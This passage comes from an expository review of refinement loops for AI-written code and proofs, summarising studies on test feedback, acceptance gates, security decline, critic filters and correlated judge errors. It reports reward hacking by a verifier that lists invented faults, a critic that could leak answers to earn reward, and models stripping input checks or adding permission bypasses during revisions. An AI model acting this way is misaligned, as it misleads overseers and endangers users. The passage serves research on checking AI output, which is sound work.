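One of the other two conditions used an earlier version's pass-or-fail result, and the other used a deliberately reversed result. The detailed results, which listed up to three failures, produced both the best first revision and the largest fall. The drop from 0.820 to 0.673 comes from the 150 runs in that condition, out of 900 in total.

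In those 150 runs, the share that had produced a correct program at some point rose from 82.0% to 84.7% and then 85.3%. By the end, 16% of the runs had produced a correct program and then lost it. Reporting only the best result so far would show steady progress and hide these losses.

After the first revision, 123 programs were correct and 27 were wrong. In the second, four runs produced their first correct program, but the number of correct programs fell to 101, so 26 that had been correct must have become wrong. The repair rate was therefore 4 in 27 (15%) and the damage rate 26 in 123 (21%). In the first revision, when every program was faulty, the repair rate had been 82%.

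This experiment measures what happens when a loop ignores a passing test. The remedy is to use the result to decide when to stop, and Gao and colleagues applied several stopping rules to the same 900 recorded runs:

| Rule for accepting a program | Runs with an accepted program | Accepted programs that were wrong | Runs with an accepted, correct program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model declares it finished | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
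| Same, and the visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| Same, and a set of extra tests passes | 77.8% | 0% | 77.8% |

Requiring the visible tests to pass removed nearly all the wrong acceptances. It also increased the number of correct programs delivered, because a run that failed the tests could continue to another revision. The extra tests may still miss errors despite the 0% in the last row. With only 30 functions, the true error rate could be as high as 9.5%, and the extra tests came from the same collection as the final hidden tests.

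#### Outdated failure reports

A test result describes one version of a program, so it can mislead the reviser once the program has changed.

To isolate this effect, Gao and colleagues saved one correct and one faulty version of each of 27 of the functions. They gave the same saved versions to a 7-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, varied only the report, and ran each condition five times. Either model could return the program unchanged. Each number below is out of 135 (27 functions, five runs each).

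| Report | Right programs damaged, 7B | Right programs damaged, 14B | Wrong programs repaired, 7B | Wrong programs repaired, 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current pass or fail | 0 | 4 | 105 | 115 |
| Current detailed results | 5 | 4 | 113 | 120 |
| Failures from the faulty version | 12 | 34 | not tested | not tested |
| No results | 0 | 10 | 97 | 126 |
| Neutral text of similar length | 2 | 17 | 105 | 119 |

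The 14B model damaged 34 correct programs when it saw the outdated failures, compared with 4 when it saw current results. The difference was 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 37). Of the experiment's twelve main comparisons, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

Neutral text damaged 17 programs, so part of the harm probably comes from giving any long report to a model that is already likely to make edits. The 14B model also repaired the most programs when it received no test results, so even accurate, current results do not always improve a repair.

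One of the functions encodes text by shifting each letter four places along the alphabet. The faulty version shifted by 12. When the 7B model received the correct version together with the faulty version's failure report, it changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The report's inputs and expected outputs were correct, but the failures it listed came from the faulty version.

#### Tying results to versions

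A loop can prevent this mix-up by storing a fingerprint, or *hash*, with every test result. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if any character of the text changes. Gao and colleagues build their procedure around it:

1. Run the tests on the current program and store the result with the hashes of the program and the tests.
2. Before using a result, compare its hashes with the current ones. If they differ, discard the result and run the tests again.
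3. Ask the reviser to choose one explicit action: keep the program, replace it, or refer the problem elsewhere.
4. Test any replacement. If it fails, keep the current program or restore the last version that passed.
5. Stop when a program passes the final check, or when the budget runs out.

The explicit choice in step 3 prevents a simple kind of damage. All five correct programs that the 7B model damaged after receiving current detailed results came from one task, where it replied "STATUS: DONE" and sent no code. These replies counted as broken programs, though they seem to have meant that no change was needed.

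In the recorded runs, the hash rule would necessarily have prevented all damage from outdated reports, because it discards those reports before the reviser sees them. Adding the explicit actions would have cut the number of damaged programs from 19 to 2 for the 7B model, but only from 69 to 33 for the 14B model, where much of the damage occurred without an outdated report. Testing each replacement before accepting it would have caught all 19 damaged programs for the 7B model and 67 of the 69 for the 14B model, because the test also catches damage that has other causes.

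#### The cost of the guard

A replay cannot show how a model would have continued after a rejection, so Gao and colleagues ran a new experiment with the 7B model. The guarded loop matched results to versions, accepted a revision only if it passed the extra tests, and kept the last verified version. The ordinary loop accepted any readable revision. Both loops ran five times from each of the same 27 correct and 27 incorrect programs, with up to three steps per run.

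| Outcome | Ordinary loop | Guarded loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right programs damaged | 13 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
| Wrong programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
| Runs that ended with an accepted, correct program | 219 of 270 | 211 of 270 |

The guard prevented all the observed damage but also blocked seven repairs. A correct program should pass the extra tests, so these repairs may have depended on partial fixes that the guard rejected before the model could finish them.

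If these rates held elsewhere, the guard would leave more programs correct whenever more than 35% of the starting programs were right (7 ÷ (7 + 13)). That threshold is rough, because all 13 damaged programs came from three tasks and chance could explain the difference. The guard also missed the researchers' preset target of fewer wrong acceptances with at most a small loss of correct ones. The ordinary loop had accepted only one wrong program, so there was almost no room to reduce wrong acceptances.

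Experiments on 24 real bugs from nine Python projects were inconclusive. Four combinations of model and software each produced between 4 and 12 accepted fixes in 288 runs. With one 32-billion-parameter model, the guarded loop accepted six wrong fixes because its tests did not detect the errors.

### Properties that no test protects

A program can keep passing its tests while becoming slower, harder to read or easier to attack. Most of the evidence concerns security, because a function that gives the right output for ordinary input may still be unsafe when an attacker chooses the input.

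In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that had passed security checks. GPT-4o revised each program ten times for each of four kinds of request, producing 400 versions. The researchers used no outside checks during the revisions, but afterwards they examined every version with automatic tools and by hand.

| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Critical ones |
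| --- | --- | --- |
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Make it better" | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

The paper's abstract reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but the results section does not show how the researchers calculated this figure. The starting programs had no known vulnerabilities, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined, so the baseline must be a later round. In the detailed results, programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities of all kinds in the first round, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

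In one series, GPT-4o received a database program that kept users' input separate from its commands, a standard defence against attackers who type commands into a form. When asked only to improve the program, GPT-4o removed this separation in round two and was joining input and commands into a single piece of text by round four. Even when the request was to improve security, security improved in only 27% of rounds, mostly early ones.

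Some of the increase probably happened because the programs grew, since a program with more features has more places for mistakes. Vulnerabilities rose with the complexity of the code. The experiment also left out the review that a developer would normally do between rounds, so it represents a worst case.

#### A scanner as the gate

An obvious response is to add a security scanner, which searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* on 24 Python and Java programs over ten rounds of revision. In their first experiment, without any protection, the scanner found more vulnerabilities in 43.7% of programs after GPT-4o revised them than before.

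They then compared several kinds of protection using GPT-5-Nano. Claude Opus 4.5, which took no part in the loop, reviewed the first and last version of each program for security problems that a scanner might overlook, such as missing input checks. The table shows how many series of revisions ended with more problems than they began with.

| Protection | More serious vulnerabilities, by scanner | More hidden problems, by reviewer | Lines changed in total |
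| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Self-Refine | 11.5% | 10.4% | 91,086 |
| Reject revisions that fail tests | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Reject revisions with new scanner warnings | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Reject both | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

When the scanner served as a gate, it found no programs that had got worse, but the reviewer found hidden decline more often than with no gate (20.8% against 12.5%). The percentages fit 96 series per method, so the rise is from 12 series to 20 and could be due to chance. The combined gate also gave the same result as no gate. The evidence that a scanner fails to prevent hidden decline is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes more.

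Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may take a clean scan to mean the code is safe, and then attempt larger changes. Their figures do not support this. The total number of changed lines was almost the same with and without the scanner gate, and the tests-only gate had the most hidden decline with far fewer changes.

In some cases, the model made code worse without triggering a warning, because the scanner had no rule against the change. The model deleted a function that checked users' input when asked to simplify a program. It replaced specific error handling with code that silently ignored errors when asked to improve performance. It created a route around the permission checks when asked for an administrator shortcut.

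SCAFFOLD-CEGIS adds a list of parts that a revision must preserve. It looks for protective functions by name, such as those beginning with "validate", and by tracing which code runs between users' input and sensitive operations. A revision must then pass the tests, cause no new scanner warnings, stay within a size limit and keep the listed protections. When the system rejects a revision, it records the reason and passes it to the reviser.

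This lowered hidden decline from 12 series in 96 to 2 (2.1%), a drop that is harder to attribute to chance. However, only 77% of the requested changes went through, compared with all of them in the unprotected loop. The result also depends on one model's judgement, and that model looked for the loss of the same protections that the system preserves.

#### Checks that report but do not reject

Even when a revision loop measures security, the score can fall between rounds if the loop doesn't reject worse versions. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) analysed 5,968 repair histories for Terraform, a language for describing cloud servers, storage and networks. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote the files, received errors from a syntax checker and a security scanner, and tried again up to five times. The loop accepted each new version regardless of the scanner's findings.

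In 13.8% of the histories, at least one security check that had passed in one round failed in the next. By a stricter count, the figure was 3.3%. The counts differ because one check can apply to several parts of a system. If a file describes two encrypted storage areas and the model rewrites it so that only one is encrypted, the ordinary count includes a loss. The strict count does not, because the check still passes for the area that is still encrypted.

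Agyekum and Santos attribute most of the gap to the measurement and consider 3.3% the more defensible figure. But leaving half of the storage unencrypted is a real loss of security, as they acknowledge, so the strict count can be too low. Both figures also include histories that ended after the first version and so could not get worse. Among the 4,440 individual revisions with scanner results before and after, 24.8% lost a check by the ordinary count and 5.2% by the strict one.

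Revisions that lost a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other revisions. Losses were more common immediately after the model had fixed a syntax error (28.1% of revisions) than between two valid versions (23.3%), though this difference was not significant by the strict count.

Security still improved overall. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% at the start to 83.4% after four rounds, then fell to 82.6% after five. The drop may reflect a change in which files were measured, because files that passed every check left the loop and the harder cases remained. Of the checks that went from passing to failing, about 37% passed again later, usually in the next round. If the loop had stopped before they recovered, it would have returned the less secure version, which an acceptance rule could have prevented.

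### Tests that the model writes itself

Many tasks come without tests, but a loop can ask the model to write some. Running the program then provides outside evidence of what the code does, but the expected answers still depend on the model's own judgement. In the median example, a model that applies the textbook formula without adjusting for Python's zero-based indexing might write a test that expects 6 for [1, 3, 5, 7] instead of 4. The correct function would fail that test and the broken one would pass.

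Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured how often model-written tests are wrong. Four models wrote ten tests for each exercise in a set of basic Python exercises, using only the written requirements. Individual expected answers were right 77% to 90% of the time. Only 44% to 59% of the test sets had no wrong answers, and a single wrong answer can make a correct program fail.

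The models then revised any program that failed its tests, for up to two rounds. The researchers compared three kinds of feedback: a message that the program was wrong, the details of the failed tests, and a trace, which listed the values of the program's variables as it ran but gave no expected answer or verdict. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval+ exercises solved after two rounds.

| Model | First program | Told it was wrong | Shown the failed tests | Shown a trace |
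| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |

Showing the failed tests lowered every model's score, and lowered it more than just saying the program was wrong. A test with a false expected answer gives the reviser a specific target, and a program that meets it is wrong. Traces avoided most of this harm, but their gains were small, given that one exercise is worth about 0.6 points, and Claude still lost about three exercises. These models are old, and newer ones probably write better tests.

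The same faulty tests did less harm on difficult problems. For GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming problems, the first programs divided as follows:

| Difficulty | Right, passed | Right, failed | Wrong, failed | Wrong, passed | Failed programs that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 32.7% | 56.6% | 8.8% | 1.9% | 87% |
| Medium | 5.1% | 28.0% | 64.6% | 2.3% | 30% |
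| Hard | 0% | 6.0% | 91.4% | 2.6% | 6% |

On easy problems, nearly nine in ten test failures were false alarms. On hard problems, the tests failed every correct program, but there were so few of those that most failures were real. One round of revision using the failed tests lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.8 points on easy problems and raised it by 2.9 on medium and 2.6 on hard ones. As with a critic, a high false-alarm rate does less harm when most drafts are wrong. Claude, however, lost 2.6 points on hard problems.

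#### Tests copied from the bug

A model can write worse tests if it sees the faulty program while writing them. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write tests for 318 Java functions from real projects, showing them either the faulty version or the developers' corrected one. They call a test misguided if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the corrected one, because such a test treats the bug as the intended behaviour. The models wrote more misguided tests, and fewer that exposed the bug, when they saw the faulty code than when they saw the corrected code.

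One function was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even if Java stored them in different forms. The faulty version treated them as unequal, and a model that read it wrote a test requiring that result. In a refinement loop, the faulty code would pass this test and the corrected code would fail it.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model describe what the function was meant to do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. Adding the description while leaving the code in the prompt was not enough. The description can also inherit the bug, because the model infers it from the same faulty code. For this reason, *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still requires a human.

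## Filtering out implausible criticism

Many drafts have no test to run or document to check them against, but a loop can still check the criticism before revising the draft. A *filter* is a step between the critic and the reviser that examines each reported problem and passes on only the plausible ones. Unlike a gate or an acceptance rule, which decides about a whole draft, a filter decides about each problem separately.

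A strict filter accepts a criticism only if the critic quotes the passage at fault and supports the objection with a reason or a counterexample, and a further check then confirms that the problem exists. *Spark-to-Paper* (2026) describes a system that writes research papers and filters criticism in a similar way. Every objection must quote the passage it challenges. The system then checks whether the problem exists, whether the draft already deals with it elsewhere, and whether it falls outside the draft's scope. It discards the objections it can refute, sends the rest for revision, and stops when no new objection survives a round.

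A program can catch criticism of text that isn't there by searching the draft for the quoted words. Wang-Lin and colleagues saw many edits aimed at nonexistent text when they pushed Qwen towards finding bugs. But the false alarm in the invented median example would meet the first two demands, because the line and formula it cites are real. Only the third demand, met for instance by working through [1, 3, 5, 7] by hand, would expose the error.

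### What a filter gains and loses

Suppose a critic reports 100 problems, of which 40 are real. A filter that keeps 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones passes on 36 real problems and 12 false ones. *Precision*, the share of reported problems that are real, rises from 40% to 75%, but the filter discards four real problems.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the number of real reports for each false one:

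odds after = odds before × (share of real reports kept ÷ share of false reports kept)

If 40 of 100 reports are real, and the filter passes 90% of real reports and 20% of false ones, the ratio of real to false reports after filtering is (40/60) × (0.9/0.2) = 3. When real problems are rarer, a larger share of the reports that pass the same filter are false. If only 10 of the 100 reports were real, it would pass 9 real and 18 false ones, so most of the reports reaching the reviser would still be wrong.

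In the earlier arithmetic, the hypothetical critic leads to a repair rate of 30% and a damage rate of 5%. If each flagged draft has one report against it, this filter lowers the repair rate to 27% and the damage rate to 1%.

| Accuracy before the round | Change without the filter (points) | Change with the filter (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | +23.0 | +21.4 |
| 60% | +9.0 | +10.2 |
| 90% | −1.5 | +1.8 |

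The filter prevents damage to 4% of the correct drafts and blocks the repair of 3% of the wrong ones, so it raises accuracy whenever more than about 43% (3 ÷ 7) of drafts are correct. An acceptance rule that accepted the same shares of repairs and harmful revisions would have the same effect on accuracy but use more computation.

Real filters can be much less selective than this one. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined add-on packages that give agents new abilities. An automatic scanner flagged 848 possible vulnerabilities in the packages' code, and the researchers compared several filters with their own manual review. The last column is calculated from the other two.

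| Filter | Real problems kept | Precision | False reports passed per 100 real problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | 99.7% | 41.9% | 138 |
| Language model, shown the nearby lines | 90.5% | 60.0% | 60 |
| Language model, shown the whole function | 63.5% | 66.5% | 32 |

Compared with the fixed rules, the model that saw the nearby lines removed 78 more false reports but also lost 9 real ones. Showing the model the whole function removed another 28 false reports but nearly as many real ones (27). The researchers decided that no filter was precise enough to replace reading every case. These reports came from a scanner that follows fixed patterns. A language model's false alarms may be harder to tell from its real findings because it explains both equally fluently.

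### CriticGPT and the price of thoroughness

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement of the trade-off. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, on programs with known faults, which they created by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used the ratings as the training signal. Each comment in a critique was attached to a quotation from the program.

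Longer critiques contained more invented bugs, as mentioned earlier, but they were also more likely to catch a given real one. To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and returned the one with the highest total:

total = predicted human rating + *w* × number of passages criticised

A larger *w* favours longer critiques. Raising it made CriticGPT's criticism more thorough but also increased the number of invented problems, with no further training. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for improving a model. The procedure chooses among whole critiques without checking individual claims, so the user still has to decide which comments to believe.

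In a second arrangement, people made that decision. Contractors started their own reviews from CriticGPT's comments and often deleted some of them. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as the model's but contained fewer invented problems, and the model alone could not match them at any setting of *w*. So confirmation can improve the trade-off between thoroughness and invented problems, while a length setting only exchanges one for the other. This filter was slow, though, since contractors took around 50 minutes per program to write a critique.

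CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people re-examined the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. This is useful for auditing data, but a reviser that acted on every report would have been responding to a false or minor complaint about three times out of four.

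### Reviewing the bug report on a proof

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, puts a filter inside the loop itself. (IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.) One model fills every role:

1. It writes a proof and then tries to improve it.
2. As verifier, it checks the proof step by step and writes a bug report. Each item must quote the passage concerned and class the problem as a critical error or a gap in the justification.
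3. In an optional step, it reviews the report and deletes items that are not real problems.
4. It revises the proof using what remains, and the new proof goes back to step 2.
5. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it has passed verification five times.

Requiring a proof to pass five checks in a row makes the verifier less likely to miss an error but more likely to reject a correct proof. If the verifier wrongly objected to a correct proof 10% of the time, independently on each check, only 59% of correct proofs would pass all five. A filter that removed four fifths of those wrong objections would raise the figure to 90%.

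Step 4 adds a further safeguard. Its prompt allows the model to disagree with an item, in which case the model should reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. A false alarm that gets past the filter can therefore lead to a clearer explanation of a correct step.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. When each model instead wrote 32 solutions and picked the best one itself, scores ranged from 21% to 38%. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, ran the pipeline with Gemini on a university competition, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

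It is unknown how much the filter contributed, because Huang and Yang did not run the pipeline without it or measure the verifier's error rates. In their experience, an error that the verifier reported as critical almost always needed some revision, even if it was not critical, while some reported gaps were too trivial for a mathematician to care about. The pipeline also used more computation than a single attempt, and there are other ways to use extra computation than revising from feedback. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes that another system, Nomos, achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, by generating, scoring and combining solutions without revising them from feedback.

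All three models failed on the sixth problem. Gemini's solution relied on a false claim that every tile in a grid must lie in one of two separate regions, and Gemini also checked the proof. Huang and Yang propose using different models for the checks but did not test this.

### A second verifier for the first

In Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the filter shapes the critic during training. The first verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the reward for this verifier depended mainly on how close its score *s*′ came to a human expert's score *s*:

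score reward = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

A verifier can still receive the full reward if it gives a flawed proof the right low score but lists faults that do not exist.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier. Experts first rated the quality of the first verifier's analyses. The researchers trained the second verifier on these ratings to judge whether the named faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating then entered the first verifier's reward:

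reward = format × score reward × quality of the analysis

The format term is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, a response with a correct score gets no reward if the second verifier rates its analysis at zero.

The average quality rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the second verifier, and the first was trained to produce analyses that the second rates highly. Some of the gain may therefore come from analyses that the second verifier overrates, a form of the reward hacking that Pan and colleagues observed with essays. Ratings by human experts would have been stronger evidence.

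The second verifier also helped to label new training proofs. The system generated several analyses of each proof, and several second opinions on each analysis that reported a fault. An analysis counted as valid if most second opinions confirmed its findings. If enough valid analyses gave the proof the lowest score found, that score became the label. If no analysis contained a confirmed fault, the proof counted as correct. Doubtful cases went to human experts or were discarded. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' but give no figure.

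This division of labour is based on the idea that confirming a named fault is easier than finding one, because the second verifier has a specific claim to test while the first has to search the whole proof. That is plausible for a claim such as "this inequality fails when *x* is negative", but less so for a claim that a step needs more justification, where the two verifiers may have different standards.

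In the final system, one model both wrote and checked proofs. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs using analyses that mostly reported faults, and continued for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks works only if the false-alarm rate is very low, since at 2% per check, with independent errors, only 27% of correct proofs would pass. The description of this search includes no step that removes false criticisms before revision, so the results are evidence for training a critic to name real faults, not for filtering its reports afterwards.

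### Confirmation in deployed code review

Companies that sell automatic code review have a practical reason to suppress false alarms, because programmers stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI trained a reviewer to accept somewhat more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. They want it to make a comment only if the expected benefit is positive:

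benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth reporting only if its expected benefit is above zero, which sets a minimum for the chance that it is right. Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting if the chance that it is real exceeds about 21%, or (5 + 10) ÷ (60 + 10). For a flaw that would waste 10 minutes, the chance must exceed 75%. In a refinement loop, nobody spends time checking, and the main harm from a false alarm is the chance that the reviser ruins the draft.

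OpenAI's reviewer gathers evidence while reviewing, by reading the rest of the software and running code, and in this account it has no separate confirmation stage. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the reviewer could use. A small amount was enough to find a large share of the known serious bugs, and additional computation mostly reduced false alarms. This fits the view that confirming a suspicion takes more work than forming one, though the test included only bugs people had already confirmed.

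Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, because a programmer may act on a false alarm or ignore a correct but unimportant comment.

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes several agents that each look for a different kind of problem, followed by a step that checks every candidate against the code's actual behaviour. A team can set its own standard of evidence, for example by requiring that any claim about behaviour cite a file and line rather than infer what code does from its name. The documentation also suggests suppressing minor new comments after the first review, so that a one-line fix does not go through seven rounds of review over style.

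Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% of reviews found something, with an average of 7.5 issues. The true false-alarm rate is probably higher than 1%, since engineers can ignore a wrong finding without marking it. Anthropic doesn't report the precision of the candidate findings before the confirmation step or how many real bugs that step discards, so readers can't calculate the filter's effect. Each review costs $15 to $25 on average, partly because more findings require more verification, and that would be a lot to spend on every round of a loop.

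Running the code is the most direct way to confirm an objection. Jin and Chen built a filter that tests both the rejected program and the reviewer's proposed fix before it accepts the objection. Farrag points out that a project's existing tests may not cover the behaviour that new code adds, in which case such a filter has no relevant test results to use.

### Training the critic on what happens next

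The designs described so far test whether a criticism is true. But a critic can correctly identify a draft as wrong without giving the reviser anything useful, so two groups instead trained critics on the result of the revision.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated the problem in *RefCritic*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 examples of good critiques and tested it on problems from the AIME 2025 competition. Its accuracy at judging whether solutions were right rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the original model scored 15.0% after revising its solutions with these critiques, compared with 14.5% with critiques from the untrained critic. The fine-tuned critic often reached the right verdict by poor reasoning and tended to point out an error without explaining how to correct it.

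They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, with a reward in two parts:

reward = *R*ⱼ + λ*R*ᵣ

*R*ⱼ is 1 if the critic's verdict is right and 0 otherwise. *R*ᵣ applies only when the critic flags a wrong draft, and equals the share of several revisions that reach the right answer. λ is the weight on *R*ᵣ. Flagging a correct draft earns no reward, and flagging a wrong one earns more if the revisions fix it. Training began with λ = 0 and continued with λ = 1. The table gives the percentage of right answers after one round.

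| Model and test | First answer | Untrained critic | Fine-tuned critic | Rewarded for verdicts | Then also for repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2025 | 14.4 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2024 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, olympiad problems | 45.8 | 45.8 | 46.6 | 51.4 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME 2025 | 49.1 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 55.1 | 56.3 |
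| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME 2024 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 71.4 | 73.5 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, olympiad problems | 77.7 | 78.8 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 80.3 |

The final critics raised the two models' AIME 2025 scores by 6.8 and 7.2 points. Rewarding repairs added 2.7 to 4.3 points on each test for Qwen. For the DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before answering, it added 1.2 points on one test and nothing on the others, so nearly all of that model's improvement came from rewarding correct verdicts. The last column also reflects additional training, which could explain part of Qwen's gain.

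A critic could earn the reward for repairs by solving the problem itself and giving the answer in its critique. Tang and colleagues filtered the fine-tuning examples to remove critiques that risked leaking a solution, but the formula for *R*ᵣ does not penalise such critiques.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to tasks without an answer key. Its method, RCO, defines a criticism's *critique utility* as the share of the resulting revisions that a judge prefers to the original draft, with a tie counting as half. In training, the reviser wrote five revisions for each criticism, and a larger Qwen model compared each revision with the draft twice, swapping the order the second time. The average of the ten verdicts was the critic's reward.

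For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained the same critics on a judge's opinion of which criticism was better, without using any revisions. The table gives critique utility, in percent, on new prompts covering dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Critic | Before training | Trained on preferred criticisms | Trained on preferred revisions (RCO) |
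| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J 13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM 13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

RCO did best for every critic, while for Llama 3 the usual kind of training was worse than none. So criticism that a judge rates highly does not necessarily help a reviser. These are old models, and GPT-4's preferences may partly reflect polish. But Yu and colleagues also report better accuracy on tests with known answers, which polish alone would not produce.

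RCO's reward can still reinforce false alarms. If the critic invents a flaw in a correct answer and the reviser responds by smoothing the wording, the judge may prefer the new version, which rewards the critic for inventing the flaw. RefCritic avoids this by checking the critic's verdict against an answer key, which most tasks do not have.

### When the filter makes the critic's mistakes

A language model checks the criticism in all these designs except those that run code or ask a person. If that model makes the same mistake as the critic, it confirms the false alarm. In the median example, a second model that also missed that Python indexes start at zero would judge the objection well supported.

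Gao and colleagues give the arithmetic for two checkers that each have some chance of accepting a wrong program:

chance that both accept = *f*₁*f*₂ + *D*

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two checkers' rates of accepting wrong programs, and *D* is the extra agreement caused by shared errors. A designer can multiply the two rates only when *D* is zero. The same identity applies to a critic and a filter if *f*₁ is the chance that the critic reports a tempting but nonexistent problem and *f*₂ is the chance that the filter would endorse it.

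Suppose both rates are 20%. If the errors are independent, 4% of such problems get past both. Gao and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.64 between the errors of two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. With that correlation, *D* is about 0.10, and 14% get past both. The filter then accepts 71% of the critic's false alarms instead of 20%. In the example with 100 reports, it would pass on 36 real and 43 false ones, and precision would rise from 40% to only 46%.

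#### Does a different model family help?

Gao and colleagues had the two Qwen models and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B judge the programs from their revision experiment. For a fair comparison, they set each model's threshold so that it accepted 70% of the programs. Wrong programs made up 5.0% of those accepted by the smaller Qwen, 4.1% of those accepted by the larger Qwen and 24.0% of those accepted by DeepSeek-Coder. About 30% of all the programs were wrong, so DeepSeek-Coder did only a little better than accepting programs at random.

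DeepSeek-Coder's errors had almost no correlation with either Qwen model's (−0.07 and 0.02), but this is of little use, because a judge that is close to guessing will look independent of any other judge. Based on these figures, the two Qwen models together would accept about 7% of the wrong programs, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Pairing either Qwen model with DeepSeek-Coder would lower this only to 5% to 6%, and DeepSeek-Coder would also reject nearly a quarter of the correct programs.

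The correlations are uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the Qwen pair runs from 0.10 to 0.94) and depend on the threshold. When each model accepted 75% of programs, all three pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Using a model from a different family therefore did not guarantee good judgement or independent errors. The models were small and judged code, not criticism, so the result applies to filters of criticism only by analogy.

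Larger surveys have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A model judging another model's answers marked wrong ones as right if it would have given them itself.

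Adding more judges does not solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine judges was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

For *k* = 9, the effective number of independent votes is 2.18. With the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise it above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

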